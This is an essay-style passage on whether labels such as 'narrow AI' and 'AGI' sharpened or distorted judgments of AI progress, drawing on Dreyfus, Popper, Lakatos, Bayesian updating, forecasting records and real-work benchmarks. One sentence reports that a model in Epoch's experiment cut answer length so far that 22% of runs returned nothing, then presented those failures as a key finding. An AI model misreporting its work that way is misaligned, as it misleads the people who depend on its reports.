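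Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, replied to Huang within hours that there was "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. He referred to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had drawn up for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. They had agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar.

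Unlike Huang and Brockman, Marcus and Brundage published their criterion and its pass mark well before Astra existed. But very few people could write the screenplay. Forrester, a consultancy, complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that Marcus had a more suitable definition available. He had helped Hendrycks and colleagues develop one that requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The ARC-AGI-3 results are some evidence that Astra could manage the video game, though a commercial game is much less tidy than a puzzle.

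Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had spent three hours that weekend supervising a model while it moved his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, but the model was GPT-5.6, so he learned little about Astra. He also suggested looking at interest rates, because each extra percentage point of economic growth should add roughly a point to real (inflation-adjusted) rates. If investors expected AI to raise growth to 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%, but they hardly moved when Astra was released. Interest rates are a good way to find out what investors expect but a poor test of breadth, since a machine could be as versatile as a person and still be too expensive to change the economy.

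### From three-digit sums to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2020, GPT-3's ability to do three-digit arithmetic was worth reporting. By the end of 2026, language models had disproved Erdős's conjecture, settled the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Unlike Deep Blue's victory at chess, these results came from a kind of system that also writes letters and computer programs.

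The results came from different systems. The AGI Society pointed out that a more capable model inside OpenAI had found the Navier–Stokes proof, and that Astra had put it into a form a computer could check and had verified it. Because OpenAI announced the proof within days of the claims about Astra, it was natural to take it as support for those claims. The Riemann proof involved Claude, which another company makes. "AI can do mathematics, control a computer and solve unfamiliar games" may be true of language models as a family without being true of each one, just as "AlphaZero plays three games" was true of a method but not of any single network.

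The proofs also weaken one of the most common complaints about these models. In September Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do, and that it lacked a creative spark. No human had proved the Riemann hypothesis in more than 160 years. Someone who agrees with Goertzel could answer that Alpöge worked with Claude, so the machine's share of the work is uncertain, or that thinking of the hypothesis takes a different sort of creativity from proving it. The second answer is more interesting because people can test it by asking models for new conjectures and seeing whether mathematicians find them worth pursuing.

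### A contract that depended on AGI

Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. That question matters more for OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, in which the term "AGI" had legal consequences for some years. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the term's role to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner in selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI, so someone had to be able to determine when AGI had been achieved.

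The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for that purpose. According to documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024, the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition is easier to check than almost any other definition of AGI. But it doesn't measure breadth, since a company could make $100 billion from one very popular product.

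Before October 2025 the decision was OpenAI's alone, and Fortune (2025) describes reports that Microsoft feared a premature declaration. On 28 October the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. Microsoft (2025) listed what depended on it:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to offering access to its models through Microsoft's cloud service, would last until AGI.
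- The agreement to share revenue would last until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

OpenAI therefore had reasons to want its model called general, while Microsoft had reasons not to. Their interests partly overlapped, because Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI and would keep its rights to use later models, including any that came after AGI, until 2032. Still, the panel would have had to settle a question on which researchers disagree, knowing that its definition might determine who got paid.

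The companies removed the difficulty on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would now continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total, and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison and The Decoder both concluded that this ended the AGI clause. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, he had a new product to sell, but his statement did not release OpenAI from its payments to Microsoft, as it might have a year earlier.

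Hanna and Bender argue that definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. The $100 billion definition is strong evidence for this. Someone's interest in a claim is a reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Critics can have interests too; Marcus, for example, had a bet on the answer.

### Objections older than the models

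Most current objections to calling language models general are older than the models. Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could not originate anything and would do only what people knew how to order it to do. Gottfried Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts that push one another, with nothing to explain perception. Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers need bodies to be intelligent. Alan Turing suggested educating a childlike machine instead of programming an adult one, and Pennachin and Goertzel later included learning from experience in their list of requirements. Brenden Lake and colleagues complained that a program needed hundreds of hours of practice at video games that people pick up in about two. Some of these objections may have been made earlier than the examples given here.

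| Objection | Early statement | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The model stops learning after training | 1950 as an aim (Turing), 2007 as a requirement (Pennachin and Goertzel) | Lasting new skills, without retraining by its makers |
| It needs far more data than a person | 2016 (Lake and colleagues) | Equal skill from a human amount of experience |
| It isn't creative | 1843 (Lovelace) | Valuable new ideas that nobody gave it |
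| It has no body | 1967 (Dreyfus) | Competent work in an unfamiliar kitchen |
| It isn't conscious | 1714 (Leibniz) | No agreed test |

Nobody devised these objections to exclude language models. Whether someone who raises one has moved the goalposts depends on what that person said before. Someone who says in 2026 that a general system must keep learning hasn't moved the goalposts if they said the same in 2007. But a person who would once have accepted the Turing test, and began to ask for continual learning only after GPT-4.5 passed it, has changed standards, even though the new standard is as old as the test.

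The objection about learning is less simple than it used to be. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, but the model can write notes and read them later. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system stores its memories in its parameters or on a scratchpad, and that scratchpads had worked far better than he thought reasonable. The results from ARC-AGI-3 support him only in part. With only its notes, Astra did much better than earlier models but much worse than it did with its reasoning preserved. The games are also short, so they don't show whether notes could replace the experience a person gains from a year in a job.

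The complaint about data conflates how much material a system has learned from with how quickly it learns a new task. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the entire internet, and no person has ever read more than a tiny fraction of it. But when Astra and members of the public played the same unfamiliar games, Astra needed about half as many actions. It can learn a new puzzle quickly, even though it has been a very slow learner over its whole history. All that reading would lower its score under Chollet's formula, but probably wouldn't matter to an employer who needs a new task done soon.

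Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning argue that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, even if it trained "until the heat death of the universe". Bergmann and Downie quote them, and also note that the leading models now handle images and speech as well as text. If those models succeeded, they would therefore not strictly refute the prediction. A body is harder to defend as a requirement for general intelligence, because people with severe paralysis can think about anything that other people can. Dreyfus's supporters might reply that people with paralysis have had a lifetime of sensation. Most of these supporters would be satisfied by a robot that could cook in a stranger's kitchen, which a language model can't do without a robot to control.

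The objection about consciousness raises Searle's old question, and the results of 2026 are evidence for or against it only if performance is somehow linked to experience.

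## Whether the labels clarified progress or shielded opinions from evidence

Test results may never settle whether a machine has experiences, but they are evidence of how much it can do and how close anyone is to building general AI. People disagree about whether the labels kept judgments of capability and progress sober or led people to disregard that evidence.

### The argument that the labels clarified

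The case in the labels' favour goes like this:

1. A machine that does one task very well usually can't do others.
2. Someone who calls the machine narrow warns people of this in advance.
3. For decades, people who expected such machines to stay within their specialities were right.
4. So the labels made judgments of progress more accurate.

MYCIN, Deep Blue and Watson all support the first premise, and Chollet explains why the pattern is so common. He quotes an old list of abilities that chess supposedly involved, including planning, evaluation and "several varieties of learning". A person with these abilities can use them to learn chess and much else. But engineers found a way to play chess that needed very few of them, and Chollet concludes that there is "no clear path from the specific to the general". The premise holds less well for methods than for finished systems. No version of AlphaGo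 could play chess, but its successors learned it by much the same method.

The third premise looks strong beside the forecasts of people who ignored it. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, collects some of them. In 1958 The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to walk, talk and "be conscious of its existence". Two years later Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Anyone who had called the programs of the time narrow would have made better forecasts than these. (The phrase "narrow AI" came into use only around 2002, so for most of those decades the credit belongs to the idea and not to the words.)

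A good record of this kind is easy to get, though. Suppose 95 of every 100 systems are narrow. Someone who calls them all narrow without looking will be right about those 95 and wrong about the five that matter most. To show that the label was informative, its users needed to pick out the exceptions, and those who kept calling ChatGPT narrow did not.

Whether the second premise is true depends on how people decide that a machine is narrow. Engineers who had seen Deep Blue's design could tell that it would be useless at draughts, and the word "narrow" let them share that conclusion with people who hadn't. But someone who calls a machine narrow only because of the task it has just done has no such knowledge to share.

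Replacing a label with a meaningless name helps to tell these cases apart. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about researchers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood something. As Mitchell recounts, he told them to call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone. The same exercise works on words that belittle a machine. If an engineer says that Deep Blue is "G0034 AI" and so can't diagnose diseases, she can still explain that everything in it concerns chess. A critic who says that a proof "needed only G0034 AI" may have no other reason to give for discounting it.

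### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who argued that intelligence needs a body, made the best-known case against treating every success as progress. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) quotes his description of the pattern he saw in the field in the 1960s: "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". He called the mistake behind it the "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that AI research has been moving along a continuum that ends in real intelligence, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

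An improvement on some measure is progress towards a goal only if the same method can eventually reach the goal, or if people learn something from the improvement that they can use in a method that will. A monkey that climbs a tree gets several metres closer to the moon, but no tree is tall enough to reach it, so getting there requires a different method.

This is a good reason not to assume that a success is a first step. But the analogy doesn't help anyone tell which successes are dead ends, so it gives no reason to assume that a particular success is one. Mitchell gives three examples of first-step talk. Admirers hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems", and GPT-3 was described as a "step toward general intelligence". Deep Blue's design turned out to be a dead end, and Watson's seems to have been one too. GPT-3's design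 did lead further. Five years after Mitchell wrote, larger models of the same broad kind, with further training, had disproved Erdős's conjecture and settled the Navier–Stokes problem. Mitchell's statement in 2021 that the path to human-level AI was unclear was fair at the time, but the description of GPT-3 as a step looks fairly accurate so far.

In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus criticised Lighthill for concluding that further optimism was unjustified because past optimism had been wrong. He pointed out that programmers might soon find ways to control the combinatorial explosion, and Lighthill had no answer to that. Dreyfus thought the deeper obstacle was that there is no complete list of the facts that might matter in everyday life. A person betting on a horse, for example, may need to know that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner, and a program can neither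 check every such fact nor safely ignore them all.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, objected in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that failing to imagine an algorithm doesn't show that none exists. He was right, since a language model can take a jockey's quarrel into account even if nobody listed quarrels as relevant facts. But Dreyfus had described a real difficulty, and it defeated the kind of program he was writing about, in which people had to spell out everything in advance.

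### The argument that the labels shielded opinions

The opposing argument also has four steps:

1. People call a task narrow after a machine has done it.
2. They don't say what a machine would have to do to stop being narrow.
3. So they can call any success narrow.
4. So no success can count against their belief that machines lack general intelligence.

The first premise is true of many people's attitude to chess, but not of every sceptic. Pennachin and Goertzel put theorem proving on their list nineteen years before the proofs of 2026. Mitchell endorsed Gary Marcus's suggestion that charades was harder for machines than Go. Charades calls for acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking, and in 2021, before anyone could know how the machines of 2026 would play it, she wrote that these abilities were far beyond any AI.

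Glossaries such as IBM's support the second premise, because they class nearly every existing system as narrow without defining where narrowness ends. ARC Prize and Hendrycks's group do say what they would accept. But *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that people who treat intelligence as a pass-or-fail threshold may dismiss systems that don't resemble us and accept good imitators without enough scrutiny. It recommends assessing intelligence along many dimensions, such as memory, embodiment and how long a system can pursue a goal. This is more accurate, but it also makes it easier for critics to avoid evidence by switching dimensions. Critics who use this approach need to say which dimension they mean and what level a system would have to reach.

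The third step is sound only if the same person does both things described in the first two. Complaints about "the sceptics" often lump together people who never proposed the same test. To show that an opinion is insulated from evidence, a critic has to follow one person's statements over time, as is possible with Hofstadter's statements about chess. Even if no expert holds an insulated opinion, the public can end up with something like one, because after each success journalists can find someone who would never have been impressed by that task.

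The best reply to the argument is that people often can't know a criterion is bad until something meets it. Nobody could have been sure in 1979 that a machine with no other abilities could beat the world chess champion. If changing one's mind about a test were always cheating, nobody could learn from a surprising result, so there has to be some way to tell honest changes from dishonest ones.

### Popper's rescues and Lakatos's monsters

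The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out. When a prediction fails, the theory's supporters can nearly always save it by changing some other assumption. Popper objected to changes that protect the theory without adding anything testable, which philosophers call ad hoc rescues.

Astronomy has a good example of a theory being rescued without an ad hoc assumption. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They worked out where to look for it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. The second rescue was still as respectable as the first, because it could also be tested. It would have been ad hoc if astronomers had added that Vulcan was undetectable.

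People who doubt that language models can reason make both kinds of move. Some may say that a model answered correctly because the solution was in its training text. Like the proposal of Neptune, this explanation can be tested, since anyone can write new problems and see whether the model still solves them. Others may say that the model produced every correct step without really reasoning. Unless they can name a problem on which the difference would show, this explanation only protects their opinion from evidence.

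The same difficulty comes up with definitions. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, examined it through an imaginary classroom discussion about solids with flat faces, called polyhedra. The class has a proof that any polyhedron with V corners, E edges and F faces satisfies

V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In a dialogue by Lakatos, pupils discuss whether every polyhedron gives 2. One brings up a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another defends the formula by saying that the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron, and redefines "polyhedron" to exclude it. He changes the definition again when more awkward solids turn up. Lakatos called this "monster-barring".

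He set it beside other ways of responding. One can surrender and drop the claim, or keep it and list the exceptions. The most productive response is to go back to the proof and find the step that the monster breaks. The proof removes one face and stretches the remaining surface flat, which is impossible with the hollow cube. The class can then state openly what it had been assuming, and see what happens without the assumption. Mathematicians who did this found a broader formula, V − E + F = 2 − 2h, for solids with h tunnels through them. (A picture frame has one tunnel and gives 0.)

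Now take the claim that anyone who can beat the world chess champion has general intelligence. Deep Blue is the monster.

| Response | What it amounts to for chess |
|---|---|
| Surrender | Winning at chess is no sign of general intelligence |
| Monster-barring | Deep Blue wasn't really playing chess |
| Listing exceptions | Winning is a sign of general intelligence, except in computers |
| Finding the hidden assumption | Winning is a sign of general intelligence in a player who had to learn the game by general means |

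The last response is essentially Chollet's. Stating the assumption excludes Deep Blue, but it also explains why a human champion's skill still impresses us and gives us reason to expect that a program with built-in chess knowledge will cope badly if someone changes the rules.

A definition changed to save a conclusion tends to exclude little besides the troublesome case. Someone who has refined a definition can give a reason that also covers other cases, including some that are awkward for their own side. For example, requiring a general system to keep learning excludes a language model whose parameters stay fixed, but it also seems to exclude a person with severe amnesia. A critic who accepts that this person's intelligence is less general than they had thought is at least applying the definition consistently. If the critic instead says that the rule is only for machines, they are monster-barring,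 which means adjusting a definition to shut out a counterexample.

### How far a success should change an opinion

Most successes deserve to count for something, and Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much. Suppose that a person thinks there is a 20% chance that the method behind some system will eventually lead to general ability. The system then succeeds at a hard task. The person had thought the chance of this was 0.6 if the method does lead to general ability and 0.2 if it doesn't. (The figures are invented.) The new probability should be

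(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28,

or about 43%. Someone who says that the task "only needed narrow AI", and so declares the success irrelevant, stays at 20%.

After one success, the two people's estimates are still fairly close. After a second success of the same strength, the first person's estimate rises to 69%, and after a third to 87%, while the other's is still 20%. Real successes are rarely independent, so 87% is too high, but 20% is much further off.

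A failure should lower the estimate from 20% to 11%, because on the same figures the system fails with probability 0.4 if the method leads to general ability and 0.8 if it doesn't. The next table compares three people before they see the result. Its last column weights the two outcomes by their overall probabilities, 28% for success and 72% for failure.

| How the person treats results | After a success | After a failure | Average |
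|---|---|---|---|
| Counts both | 43% | 11% | 20% |
| Ignores successes | 20% | 11% | 14% |
| Ignores failures | 43% | 20% | 26% |

For someone who counts both successes and failures, the average must equal the starting figure, because a person who already expected the test to persuade them should have changed their mind beforehand. Someone who ignores successes can expect, even before the test, to become more sceptical. The third row shows an enthusiast who takes every failure to mean only that the next model will do better.

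Ignoring a success is right when a specialised method would have succeeded just as often as a system with general ability. If the chance of success is 0.6 either way, a 20% estimate that the system has general ability stays at 20%. Deep Blue's victory is roughly such a case. If the chance without general ability is 0.4, the estimate rises to 27%, so a critic can discount the success only partially.

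Most of the argument is therefore about how well a specialised method would have done. People should state their estimate before they know the result, because afterwards it is easy to feel that any decent program would have managed. They may still revise the estimate if they later learn something about how the machine works. Deep Blue's win was surprising by itself, but much less so to someone who knew how fast it could search.

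Selective reporting is another good reason to discount an achievement, and it is unrelated to narrowness. Suppose a company tries ten problems of this kind and announces only that it solved at least one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of this announcement is above 99.9% when the method leads to general ability and about 89% when it doesn't. The announcement should therefore raise the estimated probability that the method leads to general ability from 20% to only 22%. When judging a reported mathematical success, it helps to know how many problems the machine tried.

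### Whether narrow work added up

Pennachin and Goertzel claimed that narrow work contributes less to general AI than people commonly believed, but nobody could check this in 2007. Language models now provide a test, even for people who don't think the models are AGI, because they can do far more kinds of tasks than any system of 2007.

Much of what went into GPT-3 and its successors came from specialised work. According to Mitchell, machine learning in the 1990s and 2000s was aimed at specific tasks, not general intelligence, and many of its practitioners preferred not to call it AI. Engineers had long used models that predict the next word in speech recognisers, to choose between phrases that sound alike. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, and tested it mainly on translation. Companies had developed even the chips for a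 narrow market, to draw the graphics in video games.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that narrow research contributes little. But Pennachin and Goertzel's reason for that claim has held up better. They argued that the best design for one part of a mind in isolation is often the wrong design for that part in a whole. No one made a language model by joining a chess program to a medical expert system and a translator. GPT-6 Astra does not contain Deep Blue's chips, MYCIN's rules or Watson's scoring techniques. Later systems used methods of learning from specialised projects, but mostly not the finished products.

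The editors' prediction about their own project was less accurate. They thought that Novamente, which mixed several approaches, had "an excellent chance" of reaching AGI, and they observed that neural networks had inspired fewer direct attempts at it. Broad ability came instead from a single kind of neural network with a very simple objective, though the editors did allow that success might come from methods "totally unrelated" to the ones in their book. Recent systems do give some support to the idea of combining components. Astra scored far better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features than with only its own notes, so what engineers build around a network can matter a great deal.

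A defender of the 2007 claim could reply that the transformer was just one of the "useful tools and insights" that Goertzel had already credited to narrow AI. That reply saves the claim but makes it hard to see what could ever count against it. A better test is what the claim led people to expect. If specialised research contributed little, the first systems with broad abilities should have come mainly from ideas developed by people working directly on general intelligence. Some of those people did matter. Legg co-founded DeepMind, and OpenAI had AGI as its stated aim when it built GPT-3. They pursued generality when most of the field did not, but they relied largely on tools that others had made for narrower jobs.

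### Low forecasts and failed tasks

If the labels led people to discount achievements too much, their forecasts should have been too low, and many were. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

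The largest errors were about mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054, but AI did so in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. In August 2025 he had also forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong, but he had made a claim that events could disprove, which people who shield their opinions from evidence avoid doing.

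Other forecasts were better. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares a survey's forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

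AI looks less capable on tests of real work than in mathematics. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models had met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff on any of the tasks Epoch set. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of what the graders were looking for and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks.

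*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round, explains that an output scoring 65% is still a failed task, because a manager would reject it or send it back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work requiring judgment. That difference is a more useful warning to an employer than the word "narrow", since all the tasks came from the same small organisation.

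No model passed any task, but by October Hong and colleagues had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try and Epoch had begun to automate it. Removing tasks once machines can do them is sensible when the aim is to find out what is left, but a test maintained this way will always show machines failing at most of its tasks. Although Hong's group disclosed what they had removed and why, a reader who sees only the headline could mistake the result for a lack of progress.

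Results are easier to interpret when a test keeps its standard fixed. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete paid freelance projects, such as designs and animations, about as well as the professional who was paid for them. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the best agent's success rate as 2.5% when the index came out and 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. A sceptic can emphasise that this agent failed at more than four projects in five, and an enthusiast that the success rate has risen sixfold, while both accept the results.

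Todd's findings and Epoch's are compatible, because people can underestimate how fast AI is improving even if it hasn't yet reached the goal. Neither shows that the labels caused anyone's mistakes. Todd explains his own mistakes without mentioning labels. He hadn't known whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he hadn't appreciated that on the curve benchmark scores were following, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. This expectation resembles a discount, since it treats success at one kind of mathematics as weak evidence about another, but he could hold it without using the word "narrow".

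Two other facts count somewhat against blaming the labels. AI researchers presumably meet them more often than the public does, yet the researchers' forecasts were better. Superforecasters also underestimated the revenue of AI companies. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. It is hard to see how calling a model narrow would cause that error, while a general tendency to underestimate rapid growth would explain both underestimates. Researchers could test directly whether the labels affect forecasts by giving forecasters the same results, describing the system to half of them as "narrow AI" and to the rest as "an AI system", and comparing their predictions. Monin and Santoro's experiment, in which reading about AI changed people's views of what is essential to being human, shows that such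 a study is feasible, but its participants made no forecasts.

### Why the meaning of AGI is still in dispute

People could settle more of these arguments if they agreed on what AGI was. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, attributes the disagreement to the way a distant goal looks sharp but blurs as one gets nearer. A wood seen from across a valley has a clear edge, but someone walking into it through scattered trees can't say exactly where it began. On this account, nobody needed a precise definition in 2007 because every existing machine plainly fell short of AGI. Brockman's remark that AGI had turned out to be blurry fits this account.

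On a second account, the dispute was there all along. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are essentially contested. Competent users keep disagreeing about where these concepts apply, because calling something art or a democracy is partly praise, and evidence cannot settle what deserves that praise. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds several features of such concepts in "general intelligence". The phrase expresses approval, it covers many components that people can weigh differently, and rival groups know that its meaning is disputed and use this to their advantage.

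Gallie also required the disputants to share an example they all accept, and *Definitional alignment* leaves open whether AGI meets this condition. Humans are the obvious candidate, but LeCun denies that they have general intelligence.

If nearness is the only problem, finer descriptions should solve it, much as a new definition did for planets. After astronomers found other bodies like Pluto at the edge of the solar system, the old idea of a planet became unclear, and in 2006 they voted on a definition. Some people still object, but astronomers can get on with their work. If Gallie's account is right, a vote on AGI would settle much less, because the losing side would say that the winners had honoured the wrong thing.

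The historical record partly supports Gallie's account. About twenty years ago, when no machine was close enough to being intelligent to make the term unclear, one survey had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Irving's account better explains why so few people at the time felt they needed a definition of AGI. Both accounts can be true, because people may not notice that they disagree about values until a real case forces them to take sides.

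Gallie's account can itself shield opinions from evidence if someone uses it to dismiss every new result as a matter of definition. He thought evidence couldn't settle where a word of praise applies, but people can agree about what a machine has done while still disagreeing about that. Marcus and Brundage didn't have to settle the meaning of AGI before betting on whether a machine would laugh at the right moments in a film.
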